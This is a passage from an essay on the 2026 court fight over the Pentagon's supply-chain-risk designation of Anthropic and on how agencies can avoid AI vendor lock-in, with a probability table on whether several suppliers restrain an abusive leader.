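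But on 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the designation under the second law. The judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for publicly criticizing it, and had denied the company a fair process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the first law's definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. She rejected the company's broader claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

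A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2-1. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse tasks that the department considered authorized. He thought the company's motives didn't matter. The court relied on Anthropic's role in training the model and its ability to supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the department can't use this law to blacklist a supplier for openly enforcing its own limits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

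The department can therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for it, but the ruling doesn't bar other agencies from using Claude. In October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

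### Can vendors check the government?

Anthropic could refuse to sell on the department's terms, but it couldn't prevent the department from doing the same things with another company's model. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised the same concerns. But Anthropic's refusal made the dispute public, much as the departures of Lebryk and King drew attention to DOGE.

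A supplier can stop the government only if the government can't replace it, and people who worry about lock-in want to keep suppliers from having that leverage. Those who like Anthropic's two restrictions might object if an irreplaceable supplier refused to help collect taxes on the rich.

The dispute is much better evidence that government can discipline vendors. Even Lin, who ruled against the department, said it was free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense-related clients, and billions of dollars overall in 2026. More than a hundred corporate customers told it they were worried about the government's actions. Other AI companies have presumably noticed these consequences. If Lin is right, officials used a security label to punish a critic, which is also a use of power beyond its stated purpose.

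The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also be a problem for law-following AI. A company might build a model to refuse illegal orders, and the model might refuse an order that the department considers legal. If a restriction built into a model can make its supplier a risk regardless of the company's motive, the department could perhaps exclude that company too.

The government's dependence on Claude varied a lot. Several agencies blocked it within hours, which suggests that staff could do without a general chatbot, at least for a while. The Department of Health and Human Services had to ask its employees afterward to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives". The Defense Department needed months to phase Claude out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help. Trade associations told the court that some contractors would have to reengineer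 the products they sold to the government.

Although the government had banned Anthropic as a supplier, the company also regained some influence after announcing a new model, Mythos, in April. It was making the model available for defensive cybersecurity work. Senior White House officials met Amodei to discuss working together, and news reports said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun deploying Mythos.

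### The case for a single supplier

Buying from one supplier can be cheaper because the supplier spreads the cost of training and support over more users and has a reason to discount a large order. The agency has one contract to manage and one company to blame when something breaks. Offices that use the same system also don't have to convert each other's files.

Security is probably the strongest argument for buying from one vendor. Each additional vendor gives the government more employees, software and data centers to vet. A small agency's security staff may check four vendors badly, but would be able to give a single vendor their full attention.

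But a flaw in the only supplier's product can affect everything that depends on it at once, and the government can get some of the other benefits without a monopoly. GSA negotiated low prices with several companies, and agencies can require a common file format, as GAO wants for eligibility data. A single supplier makes most sense for a small system that the agency could replace in a few weeks, and less sense for one used to decide prosecutions.

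### Making it possible to leave

In April 2025, OMB told agencies to write AI contracts that protect them from vendor lock-in. These protections include data and model portability, so an agency can take its records and, where possible, its customized model elsewhere. OMB also asked for clear pricing and for vendors to pass on the knowledge an agency needs to run the system.

In the invented example, suppose the contract requires the supplier to export every file in a common format and help with the move. File conversion costs nothing, rebuilding the workflows costs $1 million, and running the old system during the change costs $500,000. The total switching cost falls from $8 million to $5 million. Over three years, leaving now costs $14 million and staying costs $15 million, so the supplier has to lower its price to keep the customer.

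The other $3.5 million of the exit cost covers retraining, security approval and lost skills, and a portability clause does little to reduce these costs. An agency could reduce them by getting a second supplier approved in advance and having one office use that supplier's product for a week each year. The exercise would also show whether anyone still knew how to do the work without AI.

OMB's rules have two large gaps. They don't cover AI in national security systems, which includes much of what Anthropic and the Defense Department were fighting over. A president can also have them rewritten, as with OMB's other AI rules.

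### Why four vendors may restrain a leader less than one

Buying from several companies gives an agency more bargaining power over price. It doesn't necessarily restrain a leader. Suppose he wants AI to carry out an abusive order, and any one company's model has a 30 percent chance of refusing. The chance that the order goes through depends on how the government has divided the work:

| Arrangement | Models choose independently | Models all choose alike |
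|---|---|---|
| One supplier | 70 percent | 70 percent |
| Four suppliers, any one of which can do the job | 99 percent | 70 percent |
| Four suppliers, all of which must take part | 24 percent | 70 percent |

If a leader needs only one supplier to comply, having more suppliers helps him, because he can keep trying models until one complies. This is roughly the advantage Hegseth claimed when he told Anthropic about his other vendors. Having several suppliers restrains a leader only if he needs all of them and they don't all make the same choice.

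Giving models from different companies the same instructions removes much of their independence. Hegseth's requirement that every contract permit any lawful use pushes companies toward the same terms. An agency could go further and give every model the same system prompt. The models would still differ in how often they refuse, but a leader can pick those that refuse least.

The government could instead divide sensitive work so that no single company can complete it. One company might store the records, another supply the model that recommends whom to investigate, and a third keep the logs and answer to an inspector general. This would cost more, create more connections that can fail, and give companies more chances to blame one another.

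Limits that apply to every supplier would be harder to get around than one company's terms. Under O'Keefe's plan for Congress to approve high-risk government AI, any vendor that willfully helped with an illegal deployment would face penalties, so the president couldn't avoid the rule by switching companies. The plan would also have Congress pay generously for prototypes, because companies might otherwise hesitate to build a system that Congress could reject. Congress could also settle the Anthropic dispute by deciding when the military may use AI for domestic surveillance or autonomous killing, and those limits would bind the Defense Department whichever company it bought from.
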